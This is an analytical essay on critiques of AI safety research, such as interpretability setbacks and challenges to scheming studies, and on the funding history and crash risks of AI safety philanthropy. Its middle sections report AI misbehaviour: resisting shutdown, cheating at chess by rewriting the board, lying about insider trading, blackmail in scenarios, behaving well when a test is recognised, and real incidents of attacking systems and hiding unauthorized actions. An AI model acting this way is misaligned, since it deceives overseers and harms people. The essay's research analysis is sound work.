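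A Google DeepMind team including Smith and Rajamanoharan spent much of 2024 on this method and then tested whether it was useful. They used it to detect prompts written to get help with something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including tricks for getting past a model's safeguards that were not in the training data. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

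For comparison, the team used a linear probe, which applies the perceptron's rule to the numbers in x. The probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. With about 20 features, it worked on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on new ones, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

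A result from one task in one model proves far less than a theorem, and Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their plans. But other teams were having the same trouble. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising gains kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong simple method to compare against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test in which they knew the true features, which nobody knows for a real language model. The autoencoders recovered 9 percent of the true features.

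In March 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it was deprioritizing sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. The team did not call them useless; one had exposed quirks in the team's data, such as punctuation that indicated which prompts were harmful.

After this critique, people quickly moved to other ways of studying models, because the critics were deciding how to spend their own time. They stayed in AI safety research.

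### From one method to a whole approach

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott cited the DeepMind result in a much broader attack on mechanistic interpretability, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They wrote that the returns from the field had been "roughly nonexistent" and that it should get fewer resources.

Their main argument is that any explanation of a leading model short enough for a person to understand must leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often where a system becomes dangerous. The model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, about a billion times less. They also list earlier techniques that disappointed. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network's decision, but some maps barely changed when researchers filled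 layers of the network with random numbers.

The essay also shows how people can overgeneralize a narrow result as they repeat it. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote on the website that DeepMind researchers were cutting back on sparse autoencoders, but in the newsletter version they wrote that DeepMind was cutting back on mechanistic interpretability. Readers of *Perceptrons* similarly extended its results on single-layer networks to neural networks in general.

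Like Minsky and Papert, Hendrycks had an alternative to promote. He favors representation engineering, which he has helped develop and which studies and adjusts patterns across many neurons without tracing each one. But representation engineering is also a form of AI safety research, so if funders had taken his advice, much of the money could have stayed in the field.

The argument about size is strong against anyone who wants to explain a whole model. It is weaker against someone with a narrower question, as an example in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, illustrates. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behavior had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern v that differed between a pair of contrasting prompts, and subtracted some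 multiple c of it from the model's internal state:

x′ = x − cv.

The rate of bad behavior rose to about 8 percent. The researchers got this result without understanding most of what the model was doing, and sparse autoencoders gave them no better pattern than the one they got from two prompts.

The DeepMind team concluded that researchers should start from a safety problem, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. The team said it had been disappointed by more ambitious work, including its own, but could not rule out that such work would succeed with more time.

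Some people thought this was shortsighted. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, let alone within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if every method has to beat a simple baseline on some metric, work will survive because it improved the metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Both objections would be serious if every funder adopted DeepMind's rule. But DeepMind still described full reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

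Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved the same way. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models completely but now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gave was increased demand. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more.

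"Collapse" is therefore the wrong word. Two leading teams have made the original goal a lower priority, but they still study the insides of models and have more reason to do so than in 2024. In his introduction to an interview with DeepMind's Neel Nanda, Wiblin described "enormous hype" and growth from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, though Nanda said the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. An earlier critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, did not prevent that growth. Nobody has published how many people stopped working on sparse autoencoders or where they went.

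### The return of the single neuron

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the problem sparse autoencoders were meant to solve had mostly been a misunderstanding. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. A car detector in that circuit seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because nothing later in the network recombines the car signal. He is hard to dismiss because he is correcting his own work, as Herbert Terrace did with his chimpanzee research. Unlike Terrace's correction, which discouraged research, Cammarata's encourages it.

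Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In one open language model, he estimated that about 90 percent of these halves had one main job, 7 percent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in the model it studied. He thinks many neurons seem to do unrelated things because their jobs branch out as the model learns. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

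His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested a related claim in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the parts of a model they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. If so few neurons matter at any moment, people may be able to follow what they do.

The result looks less encouraging in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for each token (a word or part of a word) to limit the rise in error to the same 2.9 percent.

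| Model | Share of neurons needed | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest Gemma 3 | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
| Largest Gemma 3 | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

The larger model needs a smaller share of its neurons, but about twenty times as many in number. A person could understand each neuron and still be unable to follow the whole, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about size holds even if Cammarata is right.

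*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program, supports part of Cammarata's case. It examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron activates for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. These have little to do with each other, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

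A better understanding of neurons has not yet produced better detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen without any training were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, much like DeepMind's 2025 result. But the neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped auditors find hidden behaviors.

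All of this evidence is a few weeks old and comes from models whose weights are public. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their private designs. The most optimistic version is that clean neurons could be most of what interpretability needs, which Africa (2026) calls highly speculative in *David Africa's Shortform*. The approach revives an older idea, and it is too early to say whether money will follow. But Widrow's group and SRI left neural networks in the 1960s when their method stalled, whereas interpretability researchers had other methods to try without leaving their field.

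### Scheming and the signing apes

The most systematic critique of the field's evidence came from staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that funds AI safety research. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argued that research on scheming was repeating the mistakes of ape-language research, and listed four faults.

| Fault | What researchers reported | Summerfield and colleagues' objection |
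|---|---|---|
| Reliance on anecdotes | GPT-4 tried to deceive a hired worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots | A researcher suggested the hiring site and did the web browsing |
| Missing hypotheses and controls | Models gave wrong answers when told to conceal dangerous knowledge | They may just have been following instructions |
| Unclear theory | Models told to finish a task sometimes resisted being shut down | Contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend might cause the same wavering |
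| Exaggerated conclusions | Models "know" when someone is testing them | They could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use, which is a different ability |

Summerfield and colleagues accepted some findings. They agreed, for example, that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in a study where models played chess against a much stronger program, because o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its games. But the study's definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones.

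"Lessons from a Chimp" says that scheming is possible in theory and calls for better experiments because the risk should be taken seriously. But it exaggerates what happened to ape-language research after Terrace's paper, describing a wholesale withdrawal of funding when some projects kept their grants. It also illustrates each fault with examples without estimating how many studies have it, so its own case relies partly on anecdotes.

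One reply to the critics was already in the papers they criticized. The researchers who caught a model lying about insider trading in a simulated company called their result an existence proof, meaning that it showed the behavior could happen, not how often it would. That is worth knowing about a system with millions of users, but an existence proof must state clearly what it shows to exist. If blackmail is the only way a story lets the model reach its goal, the result may show only that the model can follow a plot.

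Later work has strengthened both sides. Google DeepMind's researchers looked for a small change to the prompt that would stop models from resisting shutdown, and found that models complied once the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority. This supports the critics' suspicion that confusing instructions were to blame. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment supports the other side. Anthropic's researchers changed something inside the model and its behavior changed too, which is better evidence that awareness of tests affects behavior than a quiz about old transcripts. However, the change could have had side effects, which DeepMind notes are always a difficulty with such experiments.

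The bigger change is that some of the evidence now comes from real incidents. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This answers the complaint that such behavior happens only in scenarios researchers write. It doesn't show that the systems were pursuing hidden goals of their own, and Anthropic's interpretability team now spends much of its time investigating why they acted this way.

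Summerfield and colleagues are in a position similar to that of ALPAC or Lighthill, since their employer funds the kind of research they criticized. But the institute later built up the Alignment Project for independent researchers rather than abandoning the field. Criticism from inside a funder is dangerous to a field when the funder wants to spend less, but the institute wanted better research.

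### AI as a normal technology

A challenge to the premise of AI safety research could do the field more harm than a challenge to any of its methods. In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expected AI to transform society, but over decades, because new methods have to become useful products and organizations then have to change how they work before they benefit. Where mistakes are dangerous, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

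On this view, people will have time to keep control and can do so with fairly ordinary measures, such as monitoring, limits on what a system can access and better computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor considered catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They thought it was a mistake to rely on making the model itself safe, because whether a model does harm depends on how and where people use it. They also warned that keeping powerful AI in a few hands could make society more fragile.

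If the critics are right, alignment research is less urgent than its funders believe. They did not want research on risks to stop, but they complained that too much of it measured what models could do and too little examined, for example, how criminals actually used them. A funder who agreed might move money from alignment to studies of real misuse.

Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, that AI was already spreading faster than this theory allowed. Doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganize. Later that year the two sides wrote a joint article, in which they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it became far more general, that alignment was unsolved, and that AI should not control critical systems.

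Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI can speed up AI research. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not hold back a company that was using AI internally to build better AI. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said in October 2026 that he had moved his best guess for when AI could fully improve itself from 2028 to 2027, citing breakthroughs in mathematics. Those breakthroughs are strong evidence against the view that AI's abilities would grow slowly, but weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who mostly argue that people are slow to put new abilities to use.

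### The attack on the funders

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, complained in 2025 of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". His complaint was that a few rich donors were paying for much of the apparent concern among "doomers", a mocking word for people who think AI could cause a catastrophe. In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and longtime critic of the field, published a map of nearly $3 billion in funding.

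A few donors do dominate, and some of them pay for advocacy and journalism as well as research. But you can't tell whether an experiment is sound from who paid for it. Weiss-Blatt's total is larger than Manifund's estimates of philanthropic AI safety funding for 2025 and 2026 combined, which is about $2.4 billion. It must cover more years or more kinds of spending than those estimates do, so it shouldn't be read as a yearly research budget.

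Sacks had influence over federal policy but not over Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. An attack like his could still work by making donors or grantees afraid of publicity. That did not happen in politics, at least. Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future, a political action committee set up to discourage AI regulation, received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. It had started with more than $100 million. Meanwhile, one pro-safety committee announced $4 million in spending, and another gave $3 million to support a single candidate.

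Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so they are not neutral. But Leading the Future itself reported the lack of new donations in an official filing. Campaign donations are also weak evidence about research grants. Hashim attributed much of the change to voters' reaction to incidents in which AI systems had gone out of control, and those incidents could have attracted donors even if nobody had criticized the funders.

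### Has AI safety been oversold?

AI safety researchers can exaggerate the danger or what they can do about it, and these mistakes would affect funding differently. Customers stop paying for a product that doesn't work, as companies did with expert systems, but funders trying to prevent a disaster may spend more when a remedy fails, as long as they still believe the danger is real. For example, DeepMind's disappointing results made sparse autoencoders look less useful without making advanced AI look safer.

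Remedies have been the most clearly oversold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that an "MRI for AI" might be achievable in five to ten years. That forecast can't be proved wrong before 2030, and an MRI scan shows much less than a complete wiring diagram. But many researchers did hope for something close to a complete diagram, and the two leading company teams no longer make it their main aim. Smith and colleagues, Nanda, and Hendrycks and Hiscott all thought that expectations had been too high. All of them work on AI safety or write about it sympathetically, whereas Rosenblatt's fiercest critics belonged to a rival school.

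In 2025, Summerfield and colleagues made a good case that some studies of AI scheming claimed too much. The incidents of 2026 make the general worry about scheming look more reasonable than it did then, but they don't make those studies any better.

A field is easier to trust if its claims could turn out wrong, and most of these could.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Looking inside models makes them safer | Auditors who can look inside find no more hidden problems than auditors who only read the output |
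| Models scheme | The behavior disappears when instructions are clear and the control conditions are good |
| Capable AI is hard to control | Models become much more capable, but serious incidents stay rare even where developers take few precautions |
| AI will soon improve itself without human help | 2027 and the following years pass without it |

This is harder when models can tell they are being tested. When Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly, Anthropic took the result as a sign that the test had failed. The researchers were right to be suspicious, and they checked with an experiment that could have proved them wrong. But if someone treats bad behavior as evidence of danger and good behavior as evidence of concealment, no test can refute their theory, and a skeptical funder would be right to object.

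### Could one result discredit the whole field?

*Perceptrons* was damaging partly because none of the main American groups could reliably train more than one layer of weights. AI safety research does not depend on a single method in this way. A proof that sparse autoencoders cannot work would not affect people who test models for dangerous abilities or write regulations.

Rice's theorem, an impossibility result from 1953, implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will ever behave in some particular way. This rules out a perfect test that works on every AI system, but researchers only need methods that work on the systems people actually build. Block similarly thought that a useful perceptron did not have to compute parity.

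What the methods share is a reason for doing them. Suppose there are five, and critics have a 30 percent chance of discrediting each one, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. Now add a 5 percent chance that people stop believing in the danger itself, which would make all five seem pointless. The chance of losing everything rises to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 5.2 percent.

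The numbers are invented, but with any similar numbers, nearly all the risk comes from the premise, and adding more methods hardly reduces that risk. The premise is a prediction about machines and the people who run them, so a theorem is unlikely to refute it, and several uneventful years could weaken it more than any paper.

None of these critiques has visibly reduced the field's total funding, which grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. But AI companies were making their investors rich and AI systems were causing alarming incidents, both of which could have increased funding, so it might have grown even more without the critiques. The growth is also weak evidence of what would happen in a downturn. AI kept growing for two years after McDermott warned of a winter, and Bar-Hillel's arguments against machine translation were six years old when ALPAC repeated them. A funder who needed to cut AI safety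 research in 2028 could find reasons already in print, some of them written by the field's leading researchers.

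## Past losses of AI safety funding, and estimates of the next one

AI safety research lost a major funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its charitable arm, the Future Fund, stopped paying grants it had promised. Since then, OpenAI has closed several safety teams, and the US government has renamed its AI Safety Institute and changed its purpose. Of these events, only the government's change seems to have been driven much by an argument against the field. None of the critiques published since 2025 has led to the loss of a major funder.

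### The FTX Future Fund

FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a leading donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. His Future Fund opened in late February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to ChainCatcher's *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns*. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that the fund made 262 grants and investments in its first four months, worth about $132 million, of which $20 million went to AI.

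| How the fund chose projects | All grants and investments | AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by outside "regrantors" | 168, worth $31M | 60, worth $11M |
| Open call for applications | 69, worth $26M | 15, worth $5M |
| Found by the fund's staff | 25, worth $73M | 1, worth about $4M |

(The staff figure for AI is what remains after subtracting the other two from the total.)

The fund made most of its AI grants through regrantors, more than 100 people to whom it gave budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. It usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Many recipients were individuals early in their careers, who rarely have savings or a second donor. One researcher got $42,600 for salary and computing, and more than 20 university students got $3,000 to $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly in AI safety.

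On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk published details of the balance sheet of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which showed that much of its wealth was in a digital token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them because Alameda had been using that money. The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2022), the team wrote that the fund would be unable to honor "many committed grants". A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

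So a publication did set off the collapse, but it was about the donor's accounts and had nothing to do with the grantees' research.

Several people who replied to the resignation letter by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that private warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty had circulated for years, but one of them, who worked at Lightcone, added that nobody he had talked to expected large-scale fraud. Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, had accepted a Future Fund grant despite his distrust. He explained that taking Bankman-Fried's money left more of the other funders' money for everyone else. That argument is reasonable if the donor's money is safe to spend, but some of the fund's grantees later had to give it back.

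### Emergency money and demands for repayment

When the Future Fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was the obvious organization to step in, but it first paused most new grants in the areas the two funders shared. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it said it would ask many applicants to wait about a month but would probably fund them within three months. It kept its existing commitments and made exceptions for urgent requests.

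Open Philanthropy also had less money than a year earlier. Longterm Wiki's outline of the same post includes the question of whether Open Philanthropy needed to be more selective because Meta's shares had fallen. They lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. Cryptocurrency and technology shares had both fallen as interest rates rose, so the field's two big donors had financial trouble in the same year.

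Open Philanthropy then invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had never received their money, and from those who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It recommended $753,162 to help individuals change their career plans, and listed its support for organizations separately.

When FTX failed, charities could lose the grants they were waiting for and also have to repay grants they had already spent. Under American law, a bankrupt company's estate can sometimes recover payments the company made before it failed, even from people who did nothing wrong, so that creditors share the losses more equally. FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations. By 2024 they had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, and had concluded that the smallest gifts were not worth pursuing. Effective Ventures, the parent of several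 effective altruist charities, paid back $26,786,503, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022.

AI safety research kept growing after the collapse, and its workforce nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, but this is weak evidence that the field would withstand another shock. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, and only 15 percent of its early money had gone to AI, so few established groups could have come to depend on it. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, which made many more people interested in AI's risks. The field's total size also doesn't show how many students and first-time researchers gave up when their grants fell through.

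### Team closures at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other groups.

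Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He did not say the company had found anything wrong with the research. Six months earlier, Sutskever had joined the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which probably also weakened the team's position.

Leike was leading similar work at Anthropic before the end of the month. John Schulman, who had taken over alignment research at OpenAI, followed him there in August. That October, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for very capable AI, and in February 2026 it broke up its small Mission Alignment group. But by Parmy Olson's count, OpenAI still had more safety staff in March 2026 than the other three companies she looked at combined.

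After these closures, more people probably found other jobs in the field than left it. They could do so because OpenAI's competitors were hiring. If all AI companies lost most of their value at once, a researcher whose team closed would find the other companies cutting jobs too.

### New names for government institutes

The US AI Safety Institute opened in the Commerce Department in late 2023, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for its first year. Its director left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. That month Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

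The center kept some of the old work, including tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also took on new tasks, such as assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that it considered a burden on American companies. Research into keeping AI under human control became less prominent, though the government still pays for some of it through AI Forge.

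This is the closest the field has come to losing support because of an argument. Vance and Lutnick thought that worrying about safety got in the way of winning, and did not dispute any experiment. An election had brought them into the government that paid for the institute, which gave them authority over its budget. Without the election, the same complaint would probably have had as little effect as Dreyfus's attacks on symbolic AI.

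Britain's institute has done better. It began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million, and by 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasize crime and national security, but it later created the Alignment Project. A future government could cut this budget, and British philanthropists would struggle to replace it.

### How likely is a crash?

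The next large loss could come from a fall in the stock market, because AI safety donors have so much invested in AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading AI companies will lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. He wrote the question for a strategy meeting in October, collected comments from about five people, and published them in late November for Funding Strategy Week on the Effective Altruism Forum.

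One commenter, who was generally optimistic about AI companies, thought the chance was "not that low". They had gotten an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, Anthropic's own model, but would have guessed higher themselves. Another commenter said that AI systems now forecast better than people do, so someone could ask them for a proper estimate. The 10 percent figure came with no explanation, so it is at most a starting point.

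The question also combines several events. Investors can lose faith in a company whose customers are still paying, so an 80 percent fall in value is much more likely than the same fall in revenue. A crash at one company is more likely than a crash at all of them.

A simple model shows what a 10 percent chance would imply about share prices. Suppose a share has no expected gain or loss, and its price moves randomly with a yearly volatility σ, which is roughly the size of a typical yearly change. The chance that it ends T years at less than a fifth of its starting price is

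Φ((ln 0.2 + σ²T/2) / (σ√T)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets.

| Yearly volatility | Chance of being down at least 80% after two years |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 80% | 20% |

An answer of 10 percent corresponds to a volatility of about 65 percent, which is high for a very large company but not unusual for a young one whose value depends on distant profits. For any given volatility, the true chances are somewhat higher than this model gives, because real markets have more extreme falls than it allows and because a share can drop by 80 percent and recover before the two years are up.

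Technology shares have fallen by nearly this much before. The Nasdaq index lost 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, and Meta lost about three-quarters of its value in the 14 months before November 2022. But the Nasdaq's fall took more than two years, and Meta recovered quickly.

In The News International's *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (2026), wealth advisers say that staff at AI companies asked about a bubble in nearly every meeting and that many were moving money into other investments. Advisers earn their living from such worries, so they may exaggerate them. *Anthropic's $30 trillion fantasy* (2026), by the longtime skeptic Gary Marcus, notes a report that Anthropic had asked job candidates whether they could accept its shares falling to zero. Marcus thinks pension funds and small investors will end up with the losses. Pollard mentions high borrowing costs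 and recent turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia, and TechRadar's *Anthropic says AI may 'pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity'* mentions a reported $480 billion collapse in China's AI market. This evidence makes a large fall easier to imagine but does little to establish whether the chance is 5 percent or 25 percent.

### What an 80 percent fall would do

The following illustrative calculation uses the 2026 estimates for philanthropic funders and groups the funders by whether most of their money seems to depend on AI share prices.

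| Dependence on AI shares | Funders | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Coefficient Giving, OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons | $1,459M |
| Not exposed | Longview, Astralis, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, five smaller funders | $393M |

Some of these labels are guesses. Macroscopic invests in companies and gives grants, and Longview advises many donors whose holdings are private. The calculation also treats all the wealth behind an exposed funder as AI shares, which is too pessimistic for Moskovitz and Tallinn. In this scenario, share prices drop by 80 percent and stay there, while the other funders keep giving what they gave before.

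| How exposed funders pay for grants | Total in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of their current wealth | $685M | $685M | $685M |
| The same, plus a cash reserve worth one year of grants | $1,852M | $977M | $685M |
| A fixed share of their wealth, with half their AI shares already sold for cash | $1,268M | $1,268M | $1,268M |

In the first row, exposed funders give 20 percent of $1,459 million, or $292 million, and the total falls by 63 percent. If Longview's donors are exposed too, the total falls by 72 percent, to $525 million. In the second row, funders use the reserve to keep grants at their old level for as long as they can. This gives researchers a year's warning but doesn't change the level funding eventually falls to. Selling half the shares in advance halves exposed funders' loss for as long as prices stay down.

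The $685 million in the first row is more than all these funders gave in 2025. A crash on this scale would in a sense only undo a year of growth, but organizations in the field have hired people and signed leases based on that growth. Even a plateau would leave many new researchers without jobs.

Funders can maintain their grants after a loss by giving a larger share of what remains. After an 80 percent loss, a donor who had been giving away 3 percent a year would need 15 percent of the remaining money to make the same grants, and could do so each year for more than six years. A donor who had been giving away 10 percent would need half, and would run out in two years. The OpenAI Foundation could maintain its grants especially easily, provided it could find buyers for its shares. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and a fifth of that would be about 100 times what Manifund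 expects it to give to AI safety this year.

Past behavior suggests that funders do cut back. In July 2022, after the stock market had fallen, Open Philanthropy reduced its planned support for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million. It could have afforded the full amount but preferred to save money for later years. A large donor who thinks this way would probably cut funding by between zero and the 63 percent in the table.

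The table leaves out companies' in-house research, which may be as large as all this philanthropy. A company that had lost four-fifths of its value would look for savings, and its safety researchers would compete for money with the people who build and sell its products.

### Would the money still matter?

One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might be fine, because funding "is worth much less in that world". If share prices collapse because AI has stopped improving, dangerous systems are further away and researchers have more time. Another commenter thought a crash would probably make AI less likely to take over its own development soon.

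This is a good reply for some crashes. When expert systems such as XCON disappointed their customers in the late 1980s, there was no need for a large research program on their dangers. The crash of 2000 was different, because investors lost most of their money on internet companies while the number of internet users kept growing rapidly. Chen's own example was that the government might shut down Anthropic in favor of a competitor's system, in which case AI wouldn't stall.

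Even if AI progress really slowed, today's models would stay in use, and they can already cause serious incidents. A slowdown might also be a good time for safety research, since the results would have longer to influence the next generation of systems. A team that breaks up during a slowdown can't be rebuilt quickly when progress resumes. Safety funding would probably do less good after a stall in AI progress than it does now, but donors can't know in advance whether the next crash will be of that kind.

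### Reserves, longer grants and earlier sales

A group with a reserve can continue to pay its staff while it looks for new donors. If it holds enough cash for 12 months of spending and then loses 63 percent of its income, it can carry on at full size for 19 months. If its only donor leaves, it can carry on for 12 months. A reserve invested in AI shares, as part of Epoch AI's is, would shrink in the same crash that cut the group's funding.

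The cost is that the money sits idle while the work is urgent. Let p be the chance of a crash before the group spends the reserve, d the share of a dollar's value lost by waiting, and m the amount of good a dollar does after a crash compared with a dollar in normal times. Saving is better than spending now if

(1 − d)(1 − p + pm) > 1.

If p and d are both 10 percent, a reserve is worthwhile only if a dollar does at least 2.1 times as much good after a crash as it does now. If d is 20 percent, the threshold rises to 3.5 times. If halving the field's budget doubles the value of the next dollar, then a fall from $1,852 million to $685 million makes m about 2.7, so a reserve is worthwhile when d is 10 percent but not when it is 20 percent. People who expect AI to transform the world within a year or two should therefore save less than people who expect it to take ten, even if they agree about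 the chance of a crash.

Multi-year grants protect researchers only if the funder has the money. The Future Fund made promises to its grantees that it could not keep. A funder can make a promise safer by paying in advance or by putting cash for later years in a separate account, but it then has less freedom to stop supporting a project that disappoints. Lightcone Commons' funders, by contrast, commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time. That may attract donors who would otherwise give nothing, but a group that relies on them could lose its support in a single round.

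Donors can also sell AI shares before they need the money. This would reduce the damage in the table the most, but it has been extremely expensive so far. Anthropic was worth roughly $40 billion in 2024, according to The News International. It listed at $1.5 trillion in November 2026, so a donor who sold everything in 2024 gave up most of a more than thirtyfold gain (somewhat less per share, because the company issued new shares). Donors who held on were right in hindsight, and some of the field's current growth comes from their patience. But another thirtyfold gain would make Anthropic worth $45 trillion, so holding on looks less attractive now.

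Groups could hire more slowly so that they would have fewer people to lay off in a crash, but less research would get done if no crash came. Much of the new money might take years to spend anyway because there are so few grantmakers, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, which Coefficient Giving funds. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) describes that money as arriving in a movement still recovering from FTX. Donors could sell shares and hold cash for whatever part grantmakers can't spend soon. This wouldn't delay any research, and donors would give up only the chance of further gains.
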